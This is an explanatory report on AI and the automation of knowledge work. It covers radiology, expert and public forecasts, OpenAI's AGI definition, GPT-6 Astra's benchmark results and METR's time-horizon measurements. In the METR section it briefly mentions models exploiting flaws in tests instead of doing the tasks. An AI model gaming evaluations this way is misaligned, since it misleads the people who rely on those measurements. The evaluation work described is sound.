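The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task rises with the time she gives it. If the quality of any task is zero, the output is zero. When a machine takes over a task, it does it at a fixed quality, and she spreads her hours over the remaining tasks.

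Suppose a radiologist works nine hours a day on three tasks: reading scans, advising other doctors and supervising examinations. Each hour spent on a task adds one point of quality. AI can do any of the tasks at quality 3, as well as she does in three hours. (All these figures are invented.)

| Tasks automated | Quality of the three tasks | Output | Gain from one more hour of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
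| None | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Reading | 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 | 61 | 13.5 |
| Reading and supervising | 3 × 3 × 9 | 81 | 9 |
| All three | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 0 |

Automating the reading more than doubles output, though the AI reads no better than the radiologist did. She now has four and a half hours for each of her other tasks, and the improvements in those tasks multiply. An extra hour of her time is worth 13.5 instead of 9, so the hospital has reason to pay her more.

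Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent. The same dependence can also delay automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can do the neighbouring steps too. A model that finds a nodule saves little work if a doctor must then read the whole scan again and write the report. AI could save much more work by doing all three steps.

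The model is too favourable to automation in one respect, because it allows better advice to make up for a missed tumour. In the example, output rises even if the AI reads scans at quality 1.5, half as well as the radiologist did, because she does her other tasks so much better.

The argument fails when AI takes over the last human task. In the bottom row of the table, an extra hour of the radiologist's time is worth nothing. With AI at quality 3, the hospital might still keep her, since output would fall from 81 to 27 without her. But if AI could do the last task as well as she does in nine hours, the hospital would no longer have that reason to keep her. Imas points out that employers would also gain more by automating the last task than any earlier one, because only then can they save the whole salary. Pay could therefore rise for years and then collapse, so high pay today is poor evidence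 that a job is safe from automation.

Workers can lose out earlier too. If each radiologist handles twice as many patients but the number of patients grows by only half, hospitals need a quarter fewer radiologists. Other people might also take over the remaining tasks. In an earlier book, *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors listed human roles that would survive in medical imaging, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

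### Was the prediction early or wrong?

The best evidence that Hinton's prediction was early rather than wrong comes from breast cancer screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms (breast X-rays) without a radiologist looking at them. The certificate permits automation in the strict sense for those mammograms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, called it the world's first regulatory clearance of its kind.

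The AI could greatly reduce the number of readings doctors do. In European screening programmes, two doctors read every mammogram, and Vara says about 97 percent turn out normal. If the AI cleared 60 of every 100 mammograms, a share chosen only for illustration, doctors would do between 40 and 80 readings instead of 200, depending on whether one or two of them read each remaining mammogram.

The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the AI does not clear. Constantin also noted that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software. The certificate shows that a regulator will allow software to read a mammogram without a doctor, which weakens the claim that the law will always require one. It does not establish how many screening programmes will use the software or how many cancers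 the software will miss.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, has proposed a more demanding standard for radiology as a whole. He told the Radiological Society of North America that the turning point will come when AI can competently handle the full range of tasks of a senior doctor in training, and that AI had not yet reached that point.

Hinton's prediction that AI would read images better than radiologists can fairly be called early. AI did not outperform radiologists across the board by 2021, but by the ten-year deadline it had beaten most of those in one demanding test, on one part of the body. His advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. If hospitals had followed it in 2016, the current shortage would be worse, because they would lack the radiologists who have qualified since.

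Gans sees hope for other workers in radiology, because it was a job at clear risk and has done well. But some of what protected radiologists is particular to medicine, including the rules on final reads and an ageing population's need for scans. Hinton expects call-centre workers to fare worse, because cheaper calls will not create much more demand for calls. His 2026 forecast that AI will read nearly all scans has no deadline, so it cannot be tested as his original prediction could.

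## What AI researchers and the public have expected since 2016

Hinton's prediction was one expert's view of one occupation. In the same year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do all human work (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research, and 352 replied. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority and country, though people with strong views on the subject may still have been more likely to reply.

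### Every task or every occupation

Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions describe automation in the strict sense and add the condition that the machines cost less. They concern what is possible, whether or not employers use it.

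Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50 percent chance that AI could do every task after 45 years, but took 122 years to reach the same chance for every occupation.

This 77-year gap is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations can't come later than full automation of tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by the research group that runs the surveys, explains that different people answered the two questions. Few respondents therefore contradicted themselves outright, but the two groups' answers cannot both be right.

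Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a similar gap when they repeated the survey, and wrote that they did not know the cause. They offered several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
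- They may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".
- Before dating the automation of all occupations, they had to date four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last.

The 2016 answers about AI researchers suggest that physical work is not the whole explanation. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, but expected AI research to become automatable only in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. AI researchers work mostly at a computer, so robotics can't explain the difference. It seems more likely that respondents thought of difficulties in a familiar job that they didn't think of when asked about "every task". That would also fit the 2023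 answers about which jobs would be automated last, in which respondents most often named computing and mathematical occupations, the group that includes their own.

Other changes in the wording of questions also moved the forecast dates. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which an outcome would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The first group forecast a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group forecast the same chance within 34 years.

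A weaker definition, however, made almost no difference to the forecasts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked when computers would do most professions at least as well as a typical person. This is an easier target, so it should have produced earlier dates, but his AI experts' median was 2061, compared with 2057 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. Grace and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that their result was robust. It could equally mean that respondents were estimating when human-level AI in general would arrive and paid little attention to the definition.

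### How far the dates moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version published in October 2025, set the forecasts from all three rounds side by side:

| Outcome | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
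| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the little more than a year between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the shift. The dates by which researchers saw a 10 percent chance of full automation were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, so they had not become more inclined to expect it very soon.

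*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which expectations moved the other way. People who had also answered in 2016 now gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2076, rather than by 2062. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

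The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave two dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and most people who quote it give only 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found seven papers that cited either date, of which six gave only 2047 and one gave both. Grace had pointed to the same problem in her announcement of the 2022 results, reposted in *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022), where she said her own headline date "biasedly" left out the occupation answers.

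Adamczewski recommends treating the two questions as one and giving a range. By his calculation, the typical expert saw a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Combining the questions prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it also hides a disagreement between the answers that nobody has explained. The experts also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048. When asked about occupations, many put the chance of full automation by 2100 near zero and many others put it near certainty, so few held the average view.

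### Forecasts of "most tasks"

Full automation would require much more than the "most tasks" in Suleyman's forecast. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked a question closer to his claim. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. If the share rose steadily between the last two points, it would pass half around 2025 or 2026. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do 90 percent of tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it would be able to do 99 percent within 50 years.

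By this measure, researchers in 2018 already expected most paid tasks, including physical ones, to be automatable before 2028. Like Suleyman's forecast, this one had no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can check it. Even the starting figure was a matter of opinion, since McKinsey's estimate a year earlier was more than twice as high.

### Five milestones from office work

The 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to check. Respondents estimated when each would become "feasible", which the 2023 version defined as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it within a year if it chose to. Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared many of the forecasts with what AI had achieved. In the last column, the dates for Python and factual questions come from the magazine, while the date for the essay is approximate and based on the release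 of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast (50% chance) | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | No clear date |
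| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2049 | No clear date |

AI reached the first three milestones about three years early. The forecast for best-selling fiction has changed a lot. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed predicted that AI would reach this milestone in 2034. Researchers were too optimistic about some physical tasks and games. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but Asterisk listed that milestone as missed.

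None of the three early successes automated an occupation. The Python milestone was to write textbook algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts lists. Programmers seldom write these by hand, because programming languages come with sorting built in. Looking up facts is part of many jobs but rarely a whole job, and very few people write school essays for a living. The researchers chose milestones that would be easy to recognise, and such tasks are often a small part of paid work.

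Phone banking is the exception, because the milestone describes most of a real job. AI has to help with one-off requests, such as replacing a bank card, "without annoying customers more than humans". To test this, someone would have to connect the AI to a bank's systems and compare it with human operators over many calls. A demonstration, which is enough for a sorting algorithm, would not be enough here. Banks still employ people to answer the phone, but that doesn't show whether AI could do the job.

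The later surveys show that even experts can be unreliable about what AI can already do. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016. AI Impacts kept every milestone in the survey, including any that AI might already have reached, and respondents had to answer with a number of years from the present. So they were still predicting when AI would write simple Python code when, according to Asterisk, it had already been doing so for a year or two. Some respondents may not have known this, and others may have interpreted the milestone more strictly.

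### What the public expected

Early polls of the public show a similar split between expectations for work in general and for particular jobs. Pew Research Center (2016) found that 65 percent of Americans expected robots and computers to take over, within 50 years, much of the work humans were doing at the time of the poll. But 80 percent expected their own jobs or professions to remain largely unchanged. Pew interviewed 2,001 adults in June and July 2015, and the 65 percent combines those who answered "definitely" and "probably" (ISHN, *Up to 47 percent of all jobs in the U.S. could be automated*).

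The Los Angeles Times (2016) summed up the result by saying respondents believed the threat was real, "But not for their own jobs". The two answers are less contradictory than that suggests, because occupations can survive the automation of many of their tasks. The expectation that jobs would stay largely unchanged through 50 years of such automation is harder to defend.

Only 11 percent of workers at the time were at least somewhat concerned that they might lose their jobs to automation. More of them worried about cheaper human workers, industry trends or bad management. According to The Next Web (2016), people in physical jobs were much more likely to be concerned than desk workers. Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* opened by citing Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate, which included many office jobs, but desk workers still seem to have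 associated automation with factories.

Ten years later, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did but was less optimistic about AI's effects. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, put the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. Pew had asked about jobs, while the institute asked about AI's overall effect, so the two results can't show whether people have become more worried about their own work.

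In a March 2026 study by Karger and colleagues, economists ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. They put clerical workers near the bottom, along with assemblers and machine operators, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The same economists also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6 percent in 2025. They forecast that by 2050 it would be 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow, 57 percent if it is moderate and 55 percent if it is rapid. These forecasts were very uncertain, with a range of 45.5 to 61 percent in the rapid case.

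Government statisticians publish this rate regularly, so anyone can check the forecasts against it. But it doesn't capture some of the harm AI might do. An accountant who loses her job and looks for another still counts as part of the labour force, and so does one who now earns half as much.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about office work more directly, using its own definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which differs from those of OpenAI and others. Under this definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten of their peers. It would have to do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

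The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The often-quoted 2050 therefore does not account for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057. This is a rough figure because it combines medians from separate answers.

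The institute's definition leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than people, so it should be easier to meet than the 2023 survey's "every task better and more cheaply". Yet the panel's date is later than the survey's, which was 2047. Different people answered, but the comparison again suggests that the definition affects the date less than it should.

Asking what a panel will agree on avoids the need for a perfect test, but the results are easy to misreport. In 2025, the institute presented one result as a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. An update to *Introducing LEAP* noted that the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. An expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23 percent of the panel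 to disagree.

Forecasts of test scores can be checked much sooner. The panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

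Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the long run. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed forecasts for 2025. The forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared those who expected such AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected test scores to rise at the same pace, but they disagreed about how much more AI would need before it could do people's work.

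## OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work", 2018 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI specifies how many tasks AI must do, how well, and at what cost. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used a much looser definition for far longer. Its April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". TNW reported on the charter that month in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

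Along with this definition, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping this promise requires some way to tell whether a system is AGI, but the charter contains no test.

### What each phrase would require

"Highly autonomous" concerns how much supervision the AI needs. A test would have to record that amount and set a limit, because without one people can disagree about the same system. If AI drafts every quote at the pump firm and the account manager approves each one, some would call it highly autonomous and others an assistant. The word "systems" covers more than "models" would, because it lets a developer add a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated steps.

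The charter's phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or how to measure performance. AI might beat the average bookkeeper but not the best one, or do better work on most days but make a ruinous mistake once a year. The charter also leaves out cost, which the surveys of AI researchers included. Its standard is clearly based on performance rather than employment.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure the work. In the invented sales office from the first section, AI would meet the standard if we counted tasks or hours, but not if we counted wages.

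The word "valuable" suggests counting by wages or prices, but these change once AI does the work. Suppose AI takes over work that earns $60 of every $100 in wages, and the price of that work then falls by 90 percent. That work is now worth $6, while everything else is still worth $40. AI outperforms people at 60 percent of the work at the old prices but only 13 percent at the new ones. A fair test would therefore have to fix both the list of tasks and their prices in advance.

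"Economically valuable work" includes physical work. If physical jobs earned 40 percent of wages (another invented figure) and AI could do none of them, it would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of all other work to exceed half of the total. If the standard excluded physical work, more than half of that other work would be enough. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent.

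Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase itself. She told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and "what societies choose to reward", and asked why it should set the threshold for general intelligence. This is a good objection to using the charter to define intelligence, but it matters less for whether AI can automate knowledge work, which is a question about paid work.

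OpenAI has a second definition that does not mention the economy. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson finds this no easier to test, since it does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

### The Microsoft agreement

The definition mattered legally because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) followed the clause through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

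In 2023 the companies agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that the technology site The Information described in December 2024.

The $100 billion profit threshold is easier to measure than the charter's standard, but it measures earnings rather than how much work AI can do. OpenAI could reach it with a popular product that automates little, or build AI that does most work and earn far less because rivals with similar systems forced prices down. Whether OpenAI's systems had met the threshold was also open to dispute, because they needed only the "ability" to generate the profits.

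TechRadar reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. A new agreement with Microsoft that month required an "independent expert panel" to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to use.

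The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. On 27 April they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI had not declared AGI by then, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

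OpenAI was also giving the term AGI less prominence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 as more concerned with the present than its 2018 charter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025).

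Altman still used the term, however. In a Forbes profile, he said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Information Age reported that he later called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting it was "sort of" here.

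### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not make this claim. The claim came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

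Brockman presented this as his own belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a New Stack report that Siegler quoted, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual force and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said only that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

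The announcement supported Astra's abilities with dozens of test scores. These four cover the main kinds of evidence:

| Test | Astra's score | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks on a computer | 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks | None |
| AutomationBench, professional work | 41.4% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | None |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 99.9% | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |

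Brockman emphasized computer use most, meaning the model uses the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. Before Astra, a company that wanted AI to use its sales software usually had to build a special connection to it. Astra can open the software and fill in forms directly. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent.

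The mathematical evidence included new results as well as test scores. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 240, and Astra helped reduce that figure to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set its human baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level.

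ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports how Astra scored with two scaffolds. With the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7 percent. The other scaffold kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. With that scaffold, Astra scored 99.9 percent, and still 96.7 percent with its reasoning setting switched to "none".

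Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, still a very large improvement.

### How the evidence fits the charter

Computer use is progress on autonomy because people no longer have to connect AI to each program. But OpenAI published no figures for how long people spent instructing Astra or checking its work. OpenAI says Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on consequential decisions. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive, expected "humans directing the work at a much higher level", and Brockman told Stratechery that human oversight must last "forever". Whether such a system is "highly autonomous" depends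 on how much human direction the charter allows.

People can safely do less checking of an AI model's work when they have another way to verify it. In the same interview, Brockman said that OpenAI's engineers were using a model to optimise a chip design and had a month left before a deadline. They let the model continue for that month and read its changes only afterwards, because they could verify the design by other means. Few office tasks come with such a check. The pump firm, for example, can't verify a customer's discount without looking it up.

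The evidence that Astra outperforms humans is strongest in mathematics, where work done with its help went further than specialists had. ARC-AGI-3 also includes a proper comparison with humans, but they were ordinary people playing games. For professional work, OpenAI compared Astra only with other AI models. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, well above Sol's 18.1 percent, but this doesn't show how a competent employee would have done.

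The dispute over scaffolds is less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears, because the charter refers to "systems", and businesses buy the software around a model as well as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for such a scaffold in July. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard scaffold. That is a reasonable requirement for a test of general intelligence, but the charter doesn't include it.

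Astra does less well on cost in these games. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which would be $139 per game even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed.

"Most" is the part of the charter's standard with the least support, because none of the four tests samples work from across the economy. OpenAI's own GDPval comes closer, with tasks from 44 occupations, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that the company gave no GDPval result for Astra. The omission doesn't mean that Astra would have done badly, but it leaves this central part of the standard without evidence.

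Very little economically valuable work resembles playing unfamiliar games or proving theorems about primes. The independent tester Artificial Analysis measured paid kinds of work more directly, with mixed results for Astra. According to TNW, Astra gained about 80 Elo points over Sol on long knowledge-work tasks, which on the usual scale means winning about 61 of 100 paired comparisons. But it fell by about as much on a test that weighted tasks by economic importance. None of this evidence concerned physical work.

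### Support, objections and rivals

The best support for Brockman's claim comes from people who gave Astra long pieces of real work, because their reports cover most of a job and no benchmark score does. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access and concluded that Astra could do a junior AI engineer's job, including running experiments, finding faults and starting again. It put the cost at $6 an hour, which is the price of the text one copy of Astra produces at 33 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and $50 per million tokens. The testers often ran 20 to 50 copies at once, which would cost roughly $120 to $300 an hour. These figures leave out the time people spend on review.

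Brockman also has a reasonable argument about timing. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). If so, any date for its arrival is partly arbitrary, and the release of the first model that can use ordinary office software well is a sensible choice. Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived".

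ARC Prize was more cautious about its own test. It called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations. Other companies soon caught up, so if a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, at least three would have it. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent.

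Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who ran the 2017 survey of experts and non-experts, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but the charter asks for "most" work, so AI could fail at some simple tasks and still meet it. Walsh also questioned OpenAI's motive. He said it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. With the Microsoft clause gone, Brockman could also make his claim without needing an outside panel to agree.

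Rival laboratories had used the term "AGI" in different ways before Astra. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had described the world as "on the cusp" of AGI, while Amodei disliked the term. At Microsoft, Suleyman's December 2026 forecast was close to the charter's wording but covered only digital work. He still placed the achievement in the future, so by his reckoning Astra had not met even this easier version of the standard.

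The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of unfairly changing his standard for AGI. It argued that he had helped develop one definition but now pointed to ten requirements from a bet, some of which looked more like requirements for superintelligence.

### A definition without the economy

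That earlier definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and others. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth of skills, and proficiency means depth. The definition does not refer to wages, occupations or employers.

To make this testable, Hendrycks and his co-authors drew on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed, and each of those into narrower ones. They adapted the tests that psychologists use on people and combined the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means AGI. The AI systems they tested in 2025 fell short of 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes these systems as strong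 on knowledge but critically weak in other abilities, notably storing long-term memories.

A single score can hide such a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares different ways of combining the abilities, using an exponent *p*:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. If one system scores 60 on each of three abilities and another scores 90, 80 and 10, both average 60. When *p* is −1, the first still scores 60, but the second drops to 24.

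This approach is much clearer than the charter about whom AI must match and what it must be able to do. But it doesn't measure autonomy, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the approach leaves open whether AI may rely on a person to prompt it. An AI system could therefore score 100 percent and still need a manager to give it every task.

The two definitions also differ on memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether an AI system remembers things within the model or writes them down in a file is a detail. That view is reasonable under the charter's definition, which depends only on the finished work. Hendrycks and his co-authors require long-term memory as a separate ability, so under their definition a system that did most paid work by relying on good notes could still fall short of AGI.

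An AI could also meet the 2025 definition without meeting OpenAI's standard. A well-educated adult can't do the work of an accountant, a lawyer and an engineer without years of training in each, so an AI that only matched such an adult would not outperform those professionals.

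## Task length and reliability: the METR and MIT measurements

OpenAI's charter and the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and others do not specify how often AI must get a task right. Two groups have measured how often it does for tasks of different lengths. The evaluation group METR times people on software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI. MIT FutureTech asked workers to rate AI's answers to thousands of tasks from their own occupations. As tasks get longer, AI's success rate falls steeply in METR's tests but only slightly in MIT's.

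### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

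METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates, usually by experts.

Each model then attempts every task six times, using a scaffold that gives it tools. Automatic checks decide whether it succeeded, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same S-shaped function that Frey and Osborne used to turn scores into probabilities. It can be written as:

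P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

Here *T* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *T* equals *H*, the formula gives a success rate of 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80 percent. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong.

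A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that AI can work alone for two hours. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't measure how much time AI saves people, which METR measured in its trials with programmers.

The people METR times are new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows it. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. A long task must also be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

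### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper estimated that o3, one of the best models at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

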